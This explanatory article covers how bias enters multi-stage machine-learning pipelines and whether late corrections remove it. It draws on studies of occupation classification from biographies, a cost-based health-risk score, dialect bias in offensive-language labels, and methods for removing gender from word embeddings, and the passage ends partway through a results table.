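# Where bias enters a multi-stage machine-learning pipeline, and whether it can be removed at the end

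## The stages of a learned pipeline and how bias is measured at each

A machine-learning pipeline is a sequence of stages that turns an input, such as a text or an image, into a prediction or decision. In many systems the first stage is a pretrained model, meaning one already trained on a very large, general dataset. It converts each input into a list of numbers called a representation or embedding. A small classifier, called the head, converts those numbers into a score for one task, and a rule converts the score into a decision. Engineers call earlier stages upstream and later ones downstream.

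Researchers call such a system biased when its outputs systematically disadvantage a group of people, for example by overlooking qualified women more often than qualified men. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as gender or race, is called the protected attribute. A disparity in the final decisions can originate at any stage, and an engineer can try to remove it at any stage. Changing a score or cut-off at the last stage is tempting because it requires no retraining and no access to the inside of the pretrained model, but it leaves the earlier stages unchanged.

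### From a biography to a shortlist

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built a dataset for predicting people's occupations from their online biographies. A recruiter searching the web for surgeons would face a very similar task, because few biographies have a separate field for job title. They searched sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. This produced 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. The occupation in the first sentence became the label, and the rest of the biography became the input. In one made-up example, the input mentions a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in patient support and diabetes, and the correct output is "nurse".

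The researchers inferred each person's gender from whether the text used he/him or she/her pronouns. They acknowledge that this binary coding erases people who do not fit it. They trained their classifiers on 65% of the biographies, tuned them on 10% and tested them on the remaining 25%.

One of their three systems has the stacked form described above. It looks up a pretrained vector for every word in the biography, averages the vectors, and passes the result to a logistic regression head. For each occupation, the head multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Training changes the head but not the word vectors, an arrangement known as frozen features. Of the other two systems, one uses only a record of which words occur, with no pretrained part, and the other is a recurrent neural network that starts from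 the same word vectors.

De-Arteaga and colleagues stopped at the predicted occupation. A shortlist needs one more step: compare the "surgeon" score with a cut-off t and keep every biography above it. If X is the biography, Z its embedding, R the score and Ŷ the decision (1 for shortlisted, 0 for not), the whole pipeline is

X → Z → R → Ŷ, with Ŷ = 1 when R > t.

Even without a cut-off, the classifiers treated men and women differently. The word-occurrence system recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it recognised, so a recruiter relying on it would have started from a pool more male than the one online. Across occupations, the system with averaged word vectors tended to do better on women's biographies relative to men's when the share of women in the occupation was higher, with a correlation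 of 0.86.

Deleting explicit gender clues from the text reduces bias but doesn't eliminate it. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", the gaps shrank and overall accuracy hardly changed, but the correlation for the word-vector system only fell to 0.71. Classifiers trained to predict gender from the cleaned text were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time on a sample where blind guessing would give 50%, because words like "husband", "mother" and "women" still indicated gender. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains that ignoring a protected attribute fails in general because other features redundantly encode it.

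### Where bias can enter

The first stage is pretraining, where word vectors learned from ordinary writing associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) classes this as historical bias, which can arise even when the data reflect the world accurately. A small experiment in the appendix of *Bias in Bios* suggests how such associations carry over to later stages. The researchers trained a recurrent network on cleaned biographies that never contained the word "she", then ran it on biographies with the pronouns restored. The network placed heavy weight on "she", more than the version trained with pronouns did. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the word vectors, which carry information about words absent from the task data. Attention weights (the numbers that set how much each word contributes to the network's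 summary of a text) are an imperfect guide to what drives a prediction, so the result hints at bias transfer but does not measure it.

The task examples can under-represent a group. Suresh and Guttag cite ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. About 45% of them come from the United States and 1% from China. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did markedly worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India.

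Task labels are a separate problem, because a label is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing that matters. For example, a model may use a hospital's records of the cost of care as a measure of illness. Suresh and Guttag describe two imagined colleagues who try the same fix for similar symptoms. One has a heart-attack detector that misses too many women, and it improves when she adds records of women who had heart attacks. The other has a hiring model that gives women lower scores. Adding data on women doesn't help him, because the labels are human ratings and the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones.

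Bias can also enter through the training objective. Most training minimises average error, which can be low even when error for a small group is high. Suresh and Guttag cite work showing that compressing models and training them with privacy guarantees both reduce accuracy most on under-represented data. The cut-off also matters, because a single cut-off can admit very different shares of two groups whose scores are spread differently.

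Finally, bias can come from the way components fit together. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, examined 37 real pipelines by deleting one data-preparation step at a time, retraining, and comparing the predictions. One pipeline classified loan applicants in the German Credit dataset as good or bad risks. It predicted "good" 0.5 percentage points more often for women than for men. Without its two preparation steps, it predicted "good" 11.7 points less often for women. Most of the difference came from a step that selected the highest-scoring features, which changed the prediction from good to bad for 3.6% of the men and 1.1% of the women. The full pipeline's rates were therefore nearly equal because two opposite biases offset each other. An engineer who replaced the feature selector for reasons unrelated to fairness could bring the gap back.

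In general, even a careful audit of the final decisions cannot reveal which stage was at fault. Hardt and colleagues describe two lending scenarios. In one, the score draws partly on a stand-in for the protected attribute, such as the languages people speak at home, which has no effect of its own on repayment. In the other, the score uses wealth, which does affect repayment and differs between the groups. They construct numerical versions of both in which the joint distribution of outcome, group and score is identical, so no test based only on those three quantities can tell the scenarios apart. Finding the source requires either outside knowledge of how the data arose or an experiment that changes one stage and measures the effect on the output.

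### Bias in the representation and bias in the decisions

Researchers therefore measure bias at two points. They measure intrinsic bias in the pretrained model, before anyone adapts it to a task, and extrinsic bias in the finished system's behavior on its task.

The best-known intrinsic measure is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. It starts from lists of words, say a list M of male words and a list F of female ones. For any other word w, it computes how much closer w lies to the first list than to the second:

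s(w) = average of cos(w, m) over m in M − average of cos(w, f) over f in F

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. WEAT adds up s(w) over one set of target words (such as career words), subtracts the sum over another (family words), and divides by a standard deviation to give an effect size. An extrinsic measure compares how well the system works for different groups, as with the 71% and 54.5% for surgeons, and does not involve vectors.

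Intrinsic tests are easy to run and need no task data, so it would be convenient if their results predicted bias in the final task. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) checked this across hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They raised and lowered the bias of word vectors, froze the vectors, and used them to train systems that detect hate speech or work out which person a pronoun refers to. WEAT and task bias were moderately correlated in a handful of conditions. In most they were not, and in some they moved in opposite directions.

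Intrinsic measures may fail to correlate with task bias partly because the two are measuring different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the task tests, so that both measures concerned the same bias. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even for pronouns, a gap of about 0.1 in F1 (a combined measure of missed and false detections) remained on the task when the WEAT score was zero. The choice of dataset can also produce a correlation. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took an intrinsic measure that correlated strongly with task bias when both were computed from the same dataset, recomputed it on a different one, and found almost no correlation (r² = 0.025).

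Recent language models also show only a loose link between bias in their associations and bias in their decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (X, 2026) tested eight models on Chilean surnames, some typical of the country's elite and some common. When the prompt required a model to spread 100 probability points over levels of social status, seven of the eight gave the elite names significantly more high-status points, by margins of 7 to 62. The models then scored applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid, with only the name changed on otherwise identical profiles. The name had practically no effect on the scores of five models, and for the other three the effect was small or too imprecise to support a conclusion. The correlation between association and decision effect was 0.201, but eight models are too few to estimate it precisely.

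Working on the representation can still be worthwhile. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) retrained three open language models to give stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers similar probabilities, then used the altered models to classify people by credit risk, employment and income. The decisions became fairer in most settings. This is compatible with the correlational findings, because an intrinsic score can be a poor guide to which of two systems is fairer even when a particular change to the representation makes a particular system fairer.

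Surveys classify bias corrections by when they happen. Pre-processing changes the data before training, in-processing changes the training itself, and post-processing adjusts a trained model's scores or decisions without retraining it. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 341 studies that counted 123 pre-processing methods, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, so post-processing is the least common in research. These labels become ambiguous when a pipeline has two rounds of training. Strictly, post-processing changes only the output of the head, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues use the term for a method that alters word vectors after the vectors have been trained and before the head has.

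### Error rates and fairness criteria

Extrinsic measures rest on a few counts. Take an invented shortlist for surgeons, compiled from 1,000 biographies of women and 1,000 of men:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons on the shortlist (true positives, TP) | 80 | 240 |
| Surgeons left off (false negatives, FN) | 20 | 60 |
| Others on the shortlist (false positives, FP) | 90 | 70 |
| Others left off (true negatives, TN) | 810 | 630 |
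| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The base rate p is the share of a group that is actually positive. Here, 10% of the women and 30% of the men are surgeons. The true positive rate, TPR = TP / (TP + FN), is the share of surgeons who make the list. It is 80/100 for women and 240/300 for men, or 80% for both. The false positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN), is the share of non-surgeons who make the list. It is 90/900 for women and 70/700 for men, or 10% for both. The acceptance rate, (TP + FP) / total, is 17% for women and 31% for men.

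Three criteria compare these rates. Write A for the protected attribute, with values 0 and 1, and Y for the truth.

- Demographic parity asks for equal acceptance rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).
- Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1).
- Equalized odds asks for equal opportunity and also for equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1).

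The invented shortlist satisfies equalized odds exactly but misses demographic parity by 14 percentage points. The gap De-Arteaga and colleagues report is a violation of equal opportunity, computed separately for each occupation. For women surgeons, it is 54.5% minus 71%, or −16.5 points.

Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds, object to demographic parity for two reasons. An employer could satisfy it by choosing qualified people from one group and arbitrary people from the other, as long as the percentages match. And even a perfect predictor violates it when base rates differ between groups. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. But equalized odds measures errors against the recorded label Y, so if the labels are biased, the error rates are equal only relative to a biased standard. Demographic parity does not use Y, which is an advantage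 in that case.

### What a representation without group information guarantees

One way to settle the matter upstream would be to build an embedding Z that contains no information about the protected attribute. Formally, Z is independent of A: its distribution is the same in both groups. Any head h that receives only Z then satisfies demographic parity, whatever its training. The acceptance rate in group a is a sum over the possible embeddings z:

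P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(h(z) = 1) · P(Z = z | A = a)

The first factor depends on the head, not the group, and the second is assumed to be the same for both groups, so the sum is also the same for both. This guarantee is strong because it covers heads that other people later train for other tasks on prejudiced labels. It no longer holds if the head receives another input that carries group information, and it weakens when independence is only approximate, as it usually is. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, note that the common method trains the embedding to keep a second network from predicting the group, and that group information this network fails to detect may remain in the embedding.

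The guarantee does not extend to error rates. A group's acceptance rate combines its accepted positives and its accepted negatives:

acceptance rate = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR

Suppose that both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, as equalized odds requires, and that their base rates are p₀ and p₁. Subtracting one acceptance rate from the other leaves

difference in acceptance rates = (p₀ − p₁) · (TPR − FPR).

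Demographic parity makes the left side zero, so if the base rates differ, TPR must equal FPR. The classifier is then useless, because it is as likely to shortlist a non-surgeon as a surgeon.

In the invented shortlist, for example, the acceptance rates differ by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, which matches the counts. To raise the women's rate to the men's 31%, the recruiter must list 310 women. Only 100 of the women are surgeons, so at least 210 of those listed are not, and the false positive rate for women is at least 23%, compared with 10% for men. If the recruiter instead cuts the men's rate to 17%, there are 170 places for 300 male surgeons, so their true positive rate is at most 57%, compared with 80% for women.

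Overall accuracy also suffers. Zhao and Gordon prove that under demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference in their base rates. A group's error rate is at least the distance between its acceptance rate and its base rate. Demographic parity gives both groups the same acceptance rate, which cannot be close to both base rates if they are far apart. With base rates of 10% and 30%, at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more, however good the embedding.

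Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extend the argument from decisions to whole representations. If base rates differ, an embedding whose distribution is the same in both groups, overall and also among the real positives and among the real negatives, carries no information about Y at all. They also say what partial fairness costs. For a yes-or-no decision, let ε be the gap in acceptance rates and ρ the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. Then in each group

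|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p₀ − p₁|.

The invented shortlist exactly meets this limit, since 0.14 / 0.2 = 0.7. An engineer who tolerated total gaps of only 0.05 could keep a difference of at most 0.25 between the two rates, which would produce a poor shortlist. Smola and Smola also prove the result that gives their paper its name: if the two groups' data differ in any way, passing every test on a finite checklist of fairness criteria still leaves some other criterion violated.

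The same arithmetic limits corrections at the output. An engineer who changes only the cut-off, and not the embedding or the head, can equalise acceptance rates or try to equalise error rates. If base rates differ between groups, the engineer cannot do both and keep a useful classifier. Whether a correction at the last stage removes the bias therefore depends at least partly on the measure used.

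## Bias from task labels: a health-risk score and offensive-language detection

Label bias occurs when recorded labels are wrong more often for one group than for another. It makes the error rates computed from those labels unreliable, along with any correction based on them. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) distinguishes label bias from label noise, which consists of mistakes unrelated to any group or labeller, and cites evidence that models are robust to noise but sensitive to even modest label bias. One common cause of label bias is the use of a proxy label, such as the cost of care in place of illness.

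### A health-risk score trained on cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. They apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained inputs, scores and later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients scored by one widely used tool at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool scores patients using the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. Its developer trained it to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the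 programme automatically, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration.

At the same risk score, Black patients were sicker than white patients, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off for automatically qualifying with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real score would have to predict, so a better score might not produce the same share.

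Checked against cost, the score looked fair. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. At the median score the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. Statisticians call a score calibrated across groups when people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. With R for the score, C for cost and H for the number of chronic conditions, Obermeyer and colleagues found that

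E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white].

Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the sample was insured, but poorer patients may still struggle with transport, childcare or time off work, and the researchers also cite evidence of distrust and of doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure.

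Comparing acceptance rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients, 1.90 on average against 1.20. They also qualified automatically at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients, making up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified. An auditor testing for demographic parity could have concluded that the score favoured Black patients, and a correction to equal rates would have taken places away from them.

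### Changing the label, and reviewing the score afterwards

The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients from the hospital's data, leaving out race and changing only the label. The results below come from patients held back from training.

| Training label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
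| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that wants to save money.

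The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some bias may remain even with a health label, because a count of recorded diagnoses also depends on who gets to see a doctor.

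Doctors at the hospital already reviewed the scores alongside patients' records, a form of correction at the last stage, but this made little difference. Enrolled patients were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random. In a simulation of a different late correction, the researchers picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of the original score, and the Black share rose to 26.9%. Ranking everyone by predicted health from the start gave 29.2%. A late correction could thus achieve most of the improvement here, but only by using a model trained on a better label.

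Finding that label doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* re-examines the same case using a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, and reports that its measure could identify the least biased of the three labels. The measure helps only when a better label is already among the candidates.

### Tweets in African American English

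Human labellers can introduce bias even when the label isn't a proxy for something else. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, labelled by crowdworkers. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate the probability that it was in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger. The correlations don't prove that the labels were wrong. The smaller collection began with a search for terms from a hate-speech database, and the AAE tweets it turned up could really have been more offensive.

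A classifier trained on the smaller collection learned the pattern. Among tweets that the crowdworkers had not labelled offensive, it called 46.3% of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on AAE (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). This is possible only if at least 87% of the AAE tweets in the test data were labelled offensive, so a classifier could score well on them by calling nearly all of them offensive. On a separate, general collection of tweets, it gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. Sap and colleagues treat this difference as bias because they assume that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average.

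Better evidence that the labels were at fault comes from an experiment that varied what labellers knew. Separate groups of paid workers rated the same 1,351 tweets. Workers given no extra information judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% among workers who saw the tweet's likely dialect and to 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same, so the difference must have come from the labelling. It is less clear which ratings were right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also didn't include retraining a classifier on the new ratings, so it doesn't measure how much bias would have disappeared downstream.

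The problem extends beyond these two collections. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found that classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets tended to label AAE as abusive at substantially higher rates. Labels also vary with labellers' beliefs. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

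### Labels written by language models

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models to label text. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations on pairs of texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in AAE. Eighteen of the models labelled the AAE messages toxic more often, and the average gap was 9 percentage points. All 19 were less likely to label AAE self-introductions professional in tone, by 77 points on average, and less likely to label their writers hireable, by 31 points. The test used only 35 text pairs, and Törnberg produced the AAE versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so the gaps could differ in natural writing.

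When only the name changed, however, all 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. Törnberg suggests that developers had trained the models against the most visible form of hiring bias and left the dialect bias in place. An auditor who tested hireability only by swapping names would miss the dialect bias. Törnberg also warns that the usual check, comparing a model's labels with a small set of human ones, is unlikely to reveal such effects. If the human labels are also biased against AAE, as the crowdworkers' probably were, a model can agree closely with them and still be biased.

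*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports more optimistic results. It compared three models with human annotators on four datasets and found that how well the models agreed with the humans depended mainly on how much the humans disagreed among themselves, and less on demographic differences. This doesn't contradict Törnberg's result, because a model can agree equally well with Black and white annotators overall and still change its answer when someone rewrites a text in another dialect.

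Training a second model on such labels can cause further problems. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that small classifiers trained on LLM-generated labels performed worse and gave less stable predictions, especially for rare categories. Filtering the labels and combining several classifiers only partly helped.

### A worked example of missing labels

Suppose two groups of 100 people each include 40 who need care. The records show all 40 in group A but only 20 in group B, because the other 20 rarely see a doctor. A classifier learns to reproduce the records exactly.

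| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in need | 40 | 40 |
| People in need according to the records | 40 | 20 |
| People the classifier selects | 40 | 20 |
| True positive rate, measured on the records | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, measured on the records | 0% | 0% |
| Real true positive rate | 100% | 50% |

The classifier satisfies equalized odds perfectly on the records, yet it identifies only half of the people in need in group B. An engineer who used the same labels to equalize error rates at the output would find no difference between the groups to correct.

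Demographic parity, which ignores labels, does reveal a difference, with selection rates of 40% and 20%. To remove it, the engineer could select 20 more people from group B. But the classifier was trained to treat all 80 remaining people as negatives, so its scores may be of little use for identifying which of them need care. If the engineer chose at random, 5 of the 20 would need care on average. The real true positive rate in group B would rise from 50% to 62.5%, and the other 15 places would go to people who didn't need them. The engineer would also need a reason from outside the data to believe that the groups have equal needs, because their needs appear unequal in the records.

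### When the missing labels are random

The classifier in this example can reproduce the records only because something in its inputs, such as the number of doctor's visits, separates the 20 recorded people from the 20 unrecorded ones. If the records had missed 20 people by chance, the classifier couldn't tell the two groups apart. Blum and Stangl (2019) analyse this case in *Recovering from Biased Data*, using a model in which every real positive in the disadvantaged group has the same probability ν of a negative label. They prove that training on these faulty labels under an equal-opportunity constraint can still recover the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels.

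To see why, let ν be 1/2 in the worked example, and suppose that the inputs reveal need perfectly. Selecting all 40 people in need in group B now produces 20 apparent errors, because the records list 20 of them as negative. Selecting nobody in group B also produces 20. If the records listed 21 of them as negative, selecting nobody would produce fewer apparent errors, and ordinary training would select nobody in the group. Under equal opportunity, however, a classifier that finds nobody in need in group B must also find nobody in need in group A, which adds 40 errors. Selecting everyone in need in both groups therefore produces the fewest apparent errors, and it is also the correct choice.

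Equalized odds would rule out the correct classifier in this example. That classifier selects 20 of the 80 people in group B whom the records list as negative, so its apparent false positive rate is 25% in group B, compared with 0% in group A. Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, but Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, later derived conditions under which demographic parity also recovers the best classifier, and it happens to do so in this example.

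The guarantee has conditions. Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data, equal base rates, and a best possible classifier that errs at random and at the same rate η in both groups. If the disadvantaged group makes up a share r of the population, recovery from mislabelling also requires

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

When r is at most 1/3 and η is below 1/4, this holds for any ν below 1. The larger group is then big enough to keep the classifier from rejecting everyone.

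Without a constraint, random mislabelling can do damage. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, changed positive labels to negative for the disadvantaged group in the training data of seven datasets and tested the resulting models on unaltered labels. Label bias combined with proxies for group membership could be far more harmful than removing members of the group from the training data. The proxies probably matter because the models did not receive the protected attribute, so they could distinguish a group only through other inputs.

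### Why systematic errors are harder to correct

Equal opportunity works in Blum and Stangl's model because random mislabelling leaves the true positive rate measurable. Suppose that the records include a fraction a of the real positives whom the classifier selects and a fraction b of those it misses. The rate measured on the records is

measured TPR = a·TP / (a·TP + b·FN).

If labels go missing at random, the recorded positives are in effect a random sample of the real ones, so a and b are equal and cancel. This leaves the real rate, TP / (TP + FN). In the table above, the classifier selects all 20 recorded people in group B and misses all 20 unrecorded ones, so a = 1 and b = 0, and the measured rate is 100% instead of the real 50%.

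Whether a correction at the output can work also depends on whether the label errors are random or systematic. Sharma and Deshpande show that random mislabelling multiplies each affected person's probability of a positive label by 1 − ν. This lowers the group's scores but keeps their order, so a lower cut-off for that group can correct the error without retraining. Systematic errors can change the order. A sick person who never sees a doctor may score below a healthier one who goes often, and then any cut-off that selects the sick person also selects the healthier one.

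The health-risk score fits Blum and Stangl's assumptions poorly. Spending depended on access to care, which is unlikely to be random among equally sick patients. The two groups also had different amounts of illness.

With the tweets, the suspected error is in the other direction: inoffensive tweets were labeled "offensive". If these errors were random, the false positive rate would be the one we could measure, and 46.3% would be a fair estimate for AAE. But the labels were associated with particular words. The AAE tweets that were not labeled "offensive" probably had fewer of those words, so the classifier's true false positive rate on AAE may well be higher than 46.3%.

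It is hard to tell from the records alone which kind of error they contain. The evidence came from laboratory tests and diagnoses in the health case, and from a second round of labelling in the Twitter case. Errors can also be systematic, causing bias that a single correction for error rates cannot remove. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) found such bias in estimates that relied on language models to infer people's demographic group from their names, because the models left some names unlabelled. This evidence comes from one state and two outcomes.

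Past decisions can also leave labels missing. A lender, for instance, finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a policy optimised for fairness among accepted applicants can hide the true disparity across all applicants. Decision-makers can use a second model to predict the missing labels, but its errors may distort the fairness measure.

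## Removing gender from word and sentence embeddings

Better labels do not change the gender associations that the pretrained model has learned. Since 2016, researchers have tried to remove gender from the representation, usually by editing the vectors after pretraining and before training a head on them. Removing all gender information would guarantee demographic parity for any head that received only the edited vectors, but most methods remove only some of it.

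### Projecting out a gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) introduced a four-step method that became standard. The title refers to an analogy they found in word vectors trained on Google News, where the difference between "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". They wanted to remove such associations from gender-neutral words, such as "nurse", but keep gender in words that have it by definition, such as "sister".

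1. Take pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he", and subtract one vector from the other.
2. Find the direction v, of length 1, that best summarises these differences (their first principal component).
3. Replace the vector z of every gender-neutral word with z′ = z − (z · v)v.
4. Adjust the gendered pairs so that each neutral word is equally close to both members of a pair.

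The dot product z · v measures how far z extends along v. Subtracting that much of v from z gives z′, which has no component in the gender direction (z′ · v = 0).

An invented two-coordinate example shows what this can miss. Let "she" be (1, 0) and "he" be (−1, 0), so that v = (1, 0). The second coordinate measures how strongly a word is associated with caring and clerical work.

| Word | Original vector | After removing v |
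|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| receptionist | (0.4, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| engineer | (−0.4, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| captain | (−0.6, −0.3) | (0, −0.3) |

All four words are now equally close to "he" and "she", so a test based on those two words would find no bias. But the second coordinate is still positive for both words that leaned female and negative for both that leaned male, so a head can still separate the two groups perfectly.

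Bolukbasi and colleagues knew of this problem and called it indirect bias. In their vectors, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of that association to gender. Projection weakened such links. Before projection, the five occupations nearest the softball end of the scale from softball to football included receptionist, waitress and registered nurse. Afterwards, the top five no longer included those three but did include infielder and major leaguer.

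### What remained in the corrected vectors

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much gender association remained in Bolukbasi and colleagues' corrected vectors and in GN-GloVe, whose training concentrates gender in the last coordinate so that users can drop it. They excluded words that are gendered by definition and selected those that had leaned most strongly male or female before the correction.

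In one test, an algorithm sorted 1,000 of these words into two clusters by similarity alone. In another, a non-linear classifier learned the original gender lean of 1,000 words and then predicted that of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right half the time in either test.

| Test | Projection: before | Projection: after | GN-GloVe: before | GN-GloVe: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
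| Classifier predicts original gender lean | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Removing the gender direction from a 300-dimensional embedding hardly changes the distances between gender-neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Among names of professions, the correlation between a word's original gender lean and the number of male-leaning words among its neighbours fell only from 0.747 to 0.606.

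These percentages are for the most strongly gendered words and would probably be lower for ordinary vocabulary. Gonen and Goldberg did not train a system for a practical task. They worried that a résumé classifier could learn to favour some male-associated words and extend the preference to others, without ever using "he" or "she". The second test shows that this could happen with the corrected vectors, but it does not measure how often it does.

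### Repeated projection

If gender is spread over many directions, an engineer can use a classifier to find them. This is the idea behind iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its score is w · z plus a constant, where w is a list of learned weights.
2. Remove the component of every vector along w, using the same subtraction as before. What remains lies in the classifier's null space, the set of directions that do not affect its score.
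3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group, and combine all the removals into one matrix.

In the two-dimensional example, a new classifier would find the second coordinate once v is gone, and removing that too would leave nothing. This illustrates the method's drawback, which is that every round deletes a dimension that may also carry useful information.

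Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe word vectors, each removing a direction learned from the data. A linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. After ten rounds, accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions defined by hand-picked word pairs. However, a small neural network with one hidden layer could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds.

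They then classified occupations using the Bias in Bios data, keeping the pretrained models frozen. One representation came from FastText word vectors and another from BERT, a language model that turns each biography into 768 numbers. They summarised the gender gaps in true positive rate over 28 occupations by squaring each gap, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

| Representation | Accuracy before INLP | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
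|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| FastText | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

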